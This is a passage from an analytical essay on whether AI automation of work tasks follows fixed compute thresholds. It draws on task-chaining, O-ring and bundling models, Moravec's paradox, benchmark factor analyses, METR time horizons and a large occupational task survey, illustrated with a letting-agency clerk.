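The reply works less well for the clerk's report, because the clerk doesn't know which drafts are bad. Even if a modeller treats nine reports in ten as below the threshold, the clerk has to read all ten to find the bad one, so the agency can't hand the other nine over to AI. If AI could reliably flag its doubtful drafts, the agency could send only those to the clerk. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which the best policy is a split of this kind, with AI deciding the cases where it is confident and people deciding the rest.

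Checking AI's drafts is also new work. Korinek and Suh could describe it as a new combination of old tasks, such as reading and comparing. But the amount of checking depends on how AI does the drafting, so a modeller can't fix each task's share of the work in advance.

The model in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) centres on the cost of separating tasks. In a weak bundle, AI can take over one task and leave a person with a narrower job. In a strong bundle, AI helps with the task, but the person still does the whole job. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, summarising a talk by Garicano, lists three things that can hold a bundle together: a need to synchronise actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that an employer can't measure separately. None of these is a property of the AI, so more compute doesn't necessarily weaken them.

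### The cost of passing work back and forth

When work is divided more finely, it has to change hands at more points. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can change which parts of a job AI does. In its model, work consists of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand or let AI do it, then check the result. AI can also do a chain of several consecutive steps, and the person then checks only the last one. If the check fails, AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time for a chain is therefore the time to check its last step, divided by the probability that AI gets every step right.

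In one of their examples, a job has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95 percent |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30 percent |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90 percent |

If the firm considers each step separately, it has a person do the first two and AI do the third, which takes 25 + 6 + 4 ÷ 0.9, or about 35.4 units of time. If AI does all three and the person checks only the end result, the work takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or about 15.6. The firm therefore gives AI the second step, even though AI usually fails at it and a person would do it faster. If a person did that step, there would be another interruption, and someone would also have to do or check the step before it.

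Whether a firm uses AI for a step also depends on the order of the steps. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard. The firm doesn't use AI at all if easy and hard steps alternate, but it gives AI both easy steps if they are next to each other. An easy step takes 8 units of time by hand and 6 to check, so on its own it is worth giving to AI only if AI succeeds more than 75 percent of the time (6 ÷ 8). Two easy steps in a row take 16 units by hand but still only 6 to check, so a success rate of about 61 percent on each is enough.

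The same step can therefore have different thresholds in different jobs. This is a problem for any model that gives each task one fixed compute requirement. Dividing the task further doesn't solve it, because the difference comes from the neighbouring steps.

There is some evidence that firms behave this way. Demirer and colleagues combined data on AI use with the order of steps in many kinds of work. They found that AI tends to do adjacent steps, and that it is more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones. A language model supplied the order of the steps for many occupations, but the clustering also appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. The theory generously assumes that checking catches every failure and takes no longer for a long chain than for a single step.

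A firm also pays each time it divides work between people, so it can't divide work as freely as a modeller can. In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues give an example with three tasks. If hand-offs are free, the total cost is 9 with a specialist for each task and 16 with one person doing the first two. When hand-offs take time, using three specialists costs 18.5, and combining the first two tasks costs slightly less, at 18.

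That cost can fall even if AI doesn't become able to do any new tasks. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that AI can change which tasks make up a job just by reducing the context people lose when they pass work to each other. Standard ways of passing on work can make this reorganisation sudden. The threshold modellers' reply could therefore become more accurate over time, but when it does would depend on how firms organise work as well as on compute.

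### When the quality of one task affects the others

Some tasks are hard to separate because a mistake in one reduces the value of the rest. For example, a careful inspection of a flat is of little use if the report gives the wrong address. Economists call this an O-ring process, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which output is the product of the quality of each task. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better.

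Suppose the clerk inspects the flat, writes the report and settles the deposit, each at a quality of 0.9. The quality of the whole job is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. AI can write the report at a quality of 0.8. If the clerk hands over the report and does nothing useful with the time saved, the job's quality falls to 0.65. If the extra time raises the quality of the other two tasks to 0.96, the job's quality rises slightly, to 0.74. Whether the agency should use AI for the report depends on what else the clerk can do with the time, which no test of AI's report-writing would measure.

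Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes the benefit of automating the others. Firms may need to automate several tasks together for any of the automation to be profitable, so adoption can come in jumps even when the quality of automation improves smoothly. Workers' income can also rise while a job is partly automated, because the tasks they still do become more valuable.

The chaining model has similar jumps, since a small improvement in AI can make a much longer chain worthwhile. These theories therefore support the idea of abrupt automation, but for groups of connected tasks rather than for each task at its own level of compute.

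Learning on the job can also delay a handover. In Trammell's *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. When AI can do only the first few tasks in a related group, output rises little or not at all, because workers keep doing some of those tasks to stay good at the ones AI can't do. Automating the rest of the group raises output more, since workers no longer need the practice. For example, a clerk who stops writing reports may get worse at noticing damage to a flat, so the agency could have good reason to keep the clerk writing some of them after AI can write them all.

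## Whether tasks can be ranked by the compute they need

Suppose one AI system can draft rent reminders but can't settle disputes about deposits, while another can settle disputes but can't draft reminders. No single ranking of the two tasks fits both systems. Threshold models rule out such a pair of systems, because a system with enough effective compute for the harder task must also be able to do the easier one.

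The order also has to stay the same throughout the forecast, even if developers change how they train AI. If a new training method lets AI handle disputes with less compute than reminders, a modeller who had already given reminders the lower threshold will have the order wrong. The order doesn't have to match intuitions about difficulty, though. Reminders could need more compute than disputes, as long as this was true for every system.

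### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is about the gap between what is hard for people and what is hard for computers. In 1988, in a passage quoted in the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He explained that evolution had been improving the senses and movement for a billion years, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at seeing and moving that they don't notice how hard it is.

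Moravec later estimated the computation involved. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. The retina does this for a million points ten times a second, which would take a computer a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS. But a person doing general calculation manages less than one instruction a second.

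On these figures, differences in compute explain the paradox. A clerk's brain has enormous computing power but uses it very inefficiently to add up a column of rents, so a tiny machine can do better. The brain uses that power much more efficiently when the clerk notices a stain on a carpet, and a machine needs far more compute to compete. The order of difficulty for machines differs from the order for humans, but it still depends on compute. Moravec's paradox therefore doesn't refute the threshold assumption, and Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, described the arrival of intelligent machines as "paced by the growth of computing power".

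The estimates are rough, however. In his earlier essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec put the whole brain at ten trillion operations a second, a tenth of the later figure, though his estimate for the retina was the same. He explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons in the earlier calculation and by volume in the later one.

A task's place in the order also depends on how well a machine has to do it, so neither chess nor locomotion has a fixed compute requirement until someone sets a standard for it. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. That is 30,000 times the power Moravec's robots needed to follow a road, though chess is well below locomotion in the landscape of human competence. A chess program had run in 1958 on a computer with a fraction of one MIPS, but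 Moravec says it played atrociously.

All these figures are for the computing power a machine needs while it works. They provide little information about training compute, which Davidson and *GATE* use to define their thresholds.

### Erdil's evolutionary account

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, extended Moravec's explanation and drew forecasts from it. He started from his estimate that the human genome contains about 400 megabytes of information. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. The genome is too small to contain the connections, so it can only specify how to build a brain and how the brain should learn. The rest has to come from experience.

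Erdil treats a person's childhood and youth as a training run. He estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP over the roughly one billion seconds before the age of 30. Leading AI systems already used at least as much compute, and far more data. Because he attributes differences in performance to compute, data and algorithms, he concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks at which people still outperformed AI.

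Evolution was most likely to find such algorithms for skills that are old and that greatly affected survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while mathematics is too recent. Basic communication is old, but Erdil argues that being good at it helped little when the rest of the species was bad at it.

This would also explain why people misjudge the difficulty of tasks. Nearly everyone is about equally good at the skills that evolution improved most, and people tend to regard a skill as easy when nobody is much better at it than anyone else. Erdil therefore suggests treating a larger gap between typical and outstanding performers with the same training as a sign that AI will automate the task earlier.

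Erdil (2025) defends Moravec's idea in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, but his version is harder to reconcile with a ranking by compute. He estimates the brain's lifetime training at about 10²⁴ FLOP, which the largest AI training runs had passed about two years earlier. If that is right, data and algorithms had replaced a shortage of raw compute as the reason AI could do some tasks and not others.

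Threshold models can account for better algorithms by measuring effective compute, but this applies the same multiplier to every task, and in Erdil's account the multipliers differ. AI may be nearly as efficient as the brain at reading a lease and far less efficient at repairing a boiler. A modeller could allow for this by setting a higher threshold for boiler repair, but that threshold would become too high if a discovery helped only with physical skills.

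Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would automate four kinds of work relatively early:

- abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- much of what senior managers do remotely, though he expected AI to make managers more productive rather than replace them

He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to resist automation for longer.

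The evidence on mathematics and software fits this order. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which met the gold-medal standard. Epoch AI reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that by July 2026 AI could work alone for weeks on rebuilding real programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and that the best model scored 56 percent. AI did worse on some simple perception tasks. Stanford HAI found that the best model on the ClockBench test read analogue clocks correctly 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for people.

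The predictions about mathematics and software support the theory only modestly, since someone extrapolating from existing AI might have made the same ones. Google's AI had earned a silver-medal score of 28 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad months before Erdil wrote. The predictions about art and management are harder to check because neither has an agreed test of success.

### Whether the paradox is real

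Narayanan argues that nobody had tested Moravec's paradox. A test would take a sample of all tasks and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for AI. AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as playing football or searching the web. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as judging the brightness of an image, and they seldom work on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Among the tasks they do discuss, difficulty for people and difficulty for AI will be negatively related even if they aren't across all tasks.

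Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may have evolved recently, but it may depend on everything animal brains learned earlier, and if so, AI can't master it separately. Early reasoning programs did well only in closed settings such as chess, where the rules are complete, and failed when they needed common sense.

The paradox also didn't help anyone foresee progress in computer vision, once a standard example of a hard task for machines. Object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013, although researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s.

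These objections weaken a compute ranking less than they weaken the paradox, because the ranking doesn't require any particular relationship between human and machine difficulty. The history of vision even supports the ranking to some extent, since Narayanan says the breakthrough had to wait until researchers started using graphics processors, which supplied the necessary computing power. But Narayanan's explanation for the limits of AI reasoning counts against the ranking. AI can learn from millions of chess games because it finds out at once who won. Nothing gives it equally quick and accurate verdicts on legal arguments, and more compute wouldn't change that.

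Several studies have compared how hard tasks are for humans and for machines, using narrower sets of tasks. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated how hard questions were for language models from which models got them right, then compared those estimates with human measures of difficulty. The correlations were positive but weak on ARC, a set of school science questions, and most were close to zero or negative on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam covering many subjects.

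*CogToM* (2026) tests whether AI understands what people think and perceive. On most kinds of question, models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answer. The clearest exception was a group of questions about perception, on which the experts always agreed but the models averaged below 30 percent accuracy.

AI can also succeed at tasks people fail, even when both generally find the same tasks harder. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people solved. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had got wrong. The researchers inspected those puzzles and couldn't find a single reason.

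On written questions, the relationship seems to range from nonexistent to moderately positive, which is not the reversal that Moravec's paradox describes. But these studies leave out walking and handling objects, the skills for which Moravec proposed the paradox.

### An index of automation built on the paradox

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's ideas into scores for about 19,000 tasks in the O\*NET database. Three language models rated each task from 0 to 2 on four factors:

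- how much human performance varies
- how much digital training data exists
- how much the task depends on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people find hard to put into words
- how large an advantage the brain's algorithms have over AI's

Schaal averaged the factors with equal weight and gave an occupation's core tasks double weight. Management, science and other technical occupations ranked as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Online merchants and logistics analysts were near the top, and oil-rig labourers and power-line repairers near the bottom.

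Schaal reports that this matches Erdil's predictions, but the match was almost guaranteed. The index's factors come from Erdil's essay, and the instructions to the language models used debugging software as an example of a task with abundant data. Schaal acknowledges that such examples may have influenced the ratings. The index has a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier one by Eloundou and colleagues, who asked whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. This shows that two sets of judgements agree, but language models partly made both. Schaal didn't compare the scores with tasks that firms had automated.

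Compute is not one of the four factors. If those factors determine the order in which tasks are automated, a ranking by compute can be right only to the extent that extra compute makes up for scarce data or weaker algorithms.

The index is better evidence that such orders last poorly. It correlates negatively with three indexes that researchers built before modern language models, so occupations that once seemed safe now seem exposed. Erdil gives similar examples. In a 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng included neither programming nor mathematics. The early forecasters may have guessed wrong about an order that never changed, but a modeller who assigns thresholds today has to make the same kind of guess.

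### How much one general factor explains

Test scores offer a more direct way to look for a common order. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent and equals 50 percent when C equals D. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks, uses this method.

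The formula replaces the threshold assumption's sudden step with a curve, but the order of tasks can still depend on the success rate an employer requires. Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, while another has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. To reach 50 percent, a model needs a capability of 1 on the first benchmark and 2 on the second. To reach 90 percent, it needs about 3.2 on the first but only about 2.5 on the second, so the order reverses.

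Ho and colleagues write that one number can't fully capture what a model can do, but theirs predicted scores fairly well. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation between models. Estimates of difficulty were less certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which few models had done well, and Ho and colleagues think these estimates are probably too high. Threshold models have the same weakness, which matters because the hardest tasks have the largest effect on output.

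Other researchers have used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain many test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variation in scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a related method on a less complete set of scores and attributed about half of the variation to the largest component.

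Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. The average of a model's other scores predicted 77 percent of the variation in these four. Allowing for three separate abilities raised this to 81 percent, but under another family of statistical methods the single average predicted better. The work-related benchmarks did not form a clearly separate ability.

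Part of this agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing very unequal models, since a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks is 0.73, but it warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover models with a wide range of release dates.

How individual questions rank also depends on which models a researcher compares. *RankLLM* (2026) ranked questions by difficulty using models' answers. The ranking agreed with human judgements 90 percent of the time when the models came in many sizes, but only 39 to 64 percent when they were similar in size. A rough ranking across many orders of magnitude of compute may therefore be realistic even if a fine one is not.

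It is also unclear whether the general factor measures compute. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the factor's variation. Among the 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for both compute and date explained no more of the factor's dominance than adjusting for date alone. Zhu suggests this is probably because newer models are also larger, so the data can't separate the effects of date and compute. Better data and training methods arrived over the same years and could have produced much of the same pattern.

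### Where models of similar ability differ

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. Only the deep explanation gives a modeller much reason to expect a stable order of tasks, because under the contingent one a task's place in the order depends on what developers choose to spend money on.

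The variation that remains after removing the general factor slightly favours the contingent explanation. Epoch AI found a second, much weaker component that combines strength at long computer tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". The component was only borderline statistically significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding.

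Later results are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better at software than their overall scores implied. Claude's shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to within one point on the index for two recent versions. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

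Two developers whose models have similar overall capability can therefore automate the same tasks in different orders. None of these studies converts the differences into compute, so it is hard to tell how much they would change a task's threshold. The differences are small among general-purpose models and much larger for specialised ones. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaGo, which played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. A task order that holds for today's chatbots might not hold if developers returned to building a separate system for each kind of work.

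A single scale also fits poorly when it includes people. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), most people scored almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models did the opposite. The researchers replaced the single scale with four abilities, which predicted withheld scores much better. They had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, so they needed added assumptions, such as that newer models in a family tend to improve, to arrive at one set of abilities.

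### The jagged frontier

Researchers often call this mixture of strengths and weaknesses a "jagged frontier". The term comes from a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues at Harvard, in which management consultants did tasks with or without AI. AI helped with most of the tasks, but on one chosen to be beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were more likely to get the answer wrong. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) credits the phrase to Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers.

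The contrast between AI's performance on Olympiad mathematics and on clock reading is a well-known recent example of how strange AI's order of difficulty is by human standards. A threshold model allows this, because reading clocks might have a higher threshold than solving Olympiad problems. Stanford HAI doesn't say that the same model produced both results, so the comparison is between the best performances of possibly different systems.

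Similar contrasts appear in simpler work. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 language models averaged 90 percent or more on four routine tasks, including addition and decoding letters, but struggled with sudoku and with counting the zeros in a large grid. The models shared these weaknesses, so the results are compatible with a single ranking of tasks that holds for all of them. Stanford HAI's results for tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning are also compatible with a shared ranking, because the 15 best models sometimes scored within three percentage points of each other.

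Failures on easier versions of the same task are harder to explain with a ranking. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton rewrote well-known puzzles to make the answers trivial. Leading models often failed these versions, even when they could solve differently worded problems that required the same logic. The researchers suggest that the models relied on statistical shortcuts. If so, whether a model can do a task depends partly on what the task resembles in its training data, and simplifying the task can make it harder for the model.

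More compute can even reduce performance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites research on tasks that language models do worse on as they get larger, and on others where performance falls and then recovers. Threshold models leave out both patterns because they assume that if AI can do a task at one level of compute, it can do it at every higher level. If performance on rent reminders fell and then recovered, an agency could give the task to AI, have to return it to the clerk, and later give it to AI again.

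## Tests of AI on work tasks: sudden or gradual improvement

If the clerk at the letting agency tried each new AI system on the same report about a flat's condition, then under the threshold assumption every system would fail until one had enough effective compute, and every later system would succeed. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, call this a crashing wave. AI goes from nearly always failing at a narrow group of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time. In a rising tide, success rates climb more slowly across many tasks. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide in a large survey of written work. Earlier results on software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, look more like a crashing wave.

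### A survey of more than 6,000 tasks

Mertens and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech started with the 18,786 tasks in the O\*NET database. They used the language model GPT-4 to select the 11,768 in which AI might save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for an answer. The results published in July 2026 cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, answered by 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

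People with at least six months' experience in the occupation checked that an example was realistic, rated five models' answers to it, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers didn't tell them that AI had written the answers. The ratings ran from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would probably see the work:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | needs substantial or complete rework |
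| 4 to 6 | useful after editing |
| 7 | usable without edits, minimally sufficient |
| 8 | usable without edits, as good as an average worker's |
| 9 | usable without edits, better than an average worker's |

An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 7. A draft that the clerk could fix in two minutes therefore counted as a failure, so this standard measures whether AI could take over the task rather than just help with it. Across all models and more than 60,000 ratings, 60 percent of answers succeeded. About 50 percent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better.

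Success depended surprisingly little on how long the task would take a person. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes of human work)

On this curve, the models succeed at 68 percent of 10-minute tasks, 62 percent of 100-minute tasks and 55 percent of tasks that take 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours.

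Progress over time was also gradual. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was above 70 percent. Success rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year on short and long tasks alike, so AI did not suddenly become competent at tasks of a particular length.

Mertens and colleagues had published a preliminary version in March 2026, using the same method but only about 17,000 ratings. It put success on three- to four-hour tasks at about 50 percent in mid-2024 and 65 percent in late 2025, and its curve was slightly steeper, with a slope of −0.31. The main result held in the larger sample, but some details changed. The preliminary slope for personal care and service work was −0.93, steep enough to suggest a wave in that one field, but with nearly four times as many ratings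 it was −0.39.

If the trend continues, AI will succeed at 88 to 97 percent of the tasks by 2030, depending on their length, or 85 to 96 percent if answers must be as good as an average worker's. The March version projected 80 to 95 percent by 2029 for minimally sufficient answers. Mertens and colleagues regard these projections as an upper bound, since growth in compute and improvements in algorithms may both slow.

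The slowdown that Mertens and colleagues had in mind now looks doubtful. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a November 2026 estimate by METR that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The survey's trend comes almost entirely from that earlier, slower period. METR's estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and covers only one developer.

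The survey leaves out much of what makes work difficult. The models didn't open files, use software or ask anybody a question, and the researchers told them to answer in no more than 700 words. The clerk's report would have arrived as a tidy summary of the damage, but in practice someone has to find the photographs and work out which flat they show. The ratings also cover only tasks that GPT-4 had already picked as suitable for AI, so 60 percent is not an estimate of how much of all work AI could do.

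### METR's time horizons

METR also measured how success changes with task length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

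For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from the time a human expert needs to complete it. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 percent, and the 80 percent time horizon is defined the same way. These figures measure the difficulty of tasks in human time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that they don't describe how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

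GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The first horizon is about 5.5 times as long as the second, and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 between them. At that slope, the log-odds fall by about 1.9 when tasks get ten times longer.

Mertens and colleagues also re-estimated the slope from Kwa and colleagues' data and got −1.08. For an AI that succeeds at 60 percent of tasks of a given length, the table shows the success rate each slope implies on tasks ten times as long.

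| Source of the curve | Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase in length | Success on the longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, July 2026 | 0.27 | 53 percent |
| Data of Kwa and colleagues | 1.08 | 34 percent |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 1.9 | 19 percent |

The difference in slope makes the two sets of time horizons almost impossible to compare. In the March version of the survey, the best models of late 2025 reached 50 percent success on tasks that take a person a week, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. But at 80 percent success, the survey's horizon never exceeded about five minutes, a fifth of GPT-5's. Mertens and colleagues report that their horizon doubled every 2.7 months, but warn that this is a poor measure of the pace of progress. When a curve is nearly flat, a small increase in success rates greatly lengthens the 50 percent horizon.

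Even on METR's steeper curve, success falls gradually as tasks get longer. On that curve, GPT-5 succeeds 10 percent of the time at tasks about 220 times as long as those at which it succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the horizon doubles every four months and the slope stays the same, success on tasks of a given length takes about two and a half years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. The same calculation with the survey's slope and pace gives about 12 years. A rise over two and a half years might well seem sudden to an office manager, especially if nobody tried the AI during the first two. But a model that forecasts automation year by year could represent the rise, and the threshold models leave it out.

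### The latest measurements

METR's horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5 but have become less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for a version released two and a half months earlier. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the set of tasks contained few that the model couldn't do. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on that set unreliable.

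In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, because few experts will spend weeks on a task in order to be timed.

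The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent.

### Why the two sets of results differ

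The obvious explanation is that METR tests software work, while the survey covers nearly every occupation. This difference affects the level of success, since AI's abilities vary by kind of work. For example, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

But subject matter doesn't explain why the slope is steeper in METR's data. In the survey, computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the average for all work. METR's data also include some tasks that take a person only seconds, which AI nearly always gets right, but when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks, the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99.

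How tasks get longer seems to matter more. Many of METR's longer tasks consist of steps that depend on each other, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals another fault. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It finishes 90 percent of tasks with 10 steps, 37 percent of tasks with 100 steps, and almost none with 1,000. If a better agent gets 99.9 percent of steps right, it finishes 90 percent of the 100-step tasks, though its success rate on each step is only 0.9 percentage points higher.

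Mertens and colleagues interpret their slope using a model in which it is steep if longer tasks in a field require many more steps that must all go right, and flat if the extra time goes on something else. For example, a clerk needs longer to write to 50 tenants than to five, but a mistake in one letter doesn't spoil the next.

The survey's format may have removed many of the dependent steps. An O\*NET task that takes an engineer a week might involve drawings, site visits and several rounds of calculation, but in the survey the engineer read a short description and judged an answer of at most 700 words. Mertens and colleagues argue that the length limit should, if anything, have hurt the models most on long tasks and made the curve steeper. Their argument holds if the raters held each answer to the standard of a week's work. If the raters asked only whether it was a good response to the description,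 the long tasks in the survey were much easier than the real tasks they represented.

Scoring also differs. METR mostly uses automatic pass-or-fail checks, while the survey relies on one person's opinion of each answer. Mertens and colleagues think errors in these opinions are unlikely to have distorted their results much. But such errors flatten the curve when the outcome is yes or no, because some bad answers pass and some good ones fail at every task length. The effect is probably too small to explain the whole difference. If raters were equally likely to make either mistake, they would have to misjudge about three answers in eight to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27. Errors in the estimated task lengths would also flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference.

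Neither set of tasks is much like ordinary work. METR's are self-contained and clearly specified, and METR says that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's chart with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the companies' data. For long projects whose steps depend on each other, METR's curve is probably the better guide to how sudden or gradual improvement is, even if it overstates the length of the tasks agents can complete. The survey is more informative about work that someone can describe in a paragraph and answer in a page.

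### How scoring can create a step

Researchers had already argued about whether language models improve suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. On some tests, including multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed close to zero as models grew, then rose sharply. If abilities did appear this way, nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models, and the threshold assumption would have strong support.

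Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. If a test requires a five-digit answer and gives no credit unless every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get about 3 percent of answers right. At 80 percent accuracy on each digit, it will get 33 percent of answers right, and at 95 percent, it will get 77 percent. The ability therefore seems to appear from almost nothing on a graph of correct answers, even when the share of correct digits rises steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave models credit for partly correct answers, the improvement looked much less sudden.

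This argument weakens the threshold assumption less than it may seem to, because employers often use the stricter score. A rent reminder for £1,950 is worthless if the tenant owes £1,250, even though only one digit is wrong. When only a perfect result has value, the economic effect of AI can arrive suddenly while its underlying skill improves smoothly. For a report that the clerk can correct, partial success saves time, so the gradual score is a better measure of the report's value to the agency.

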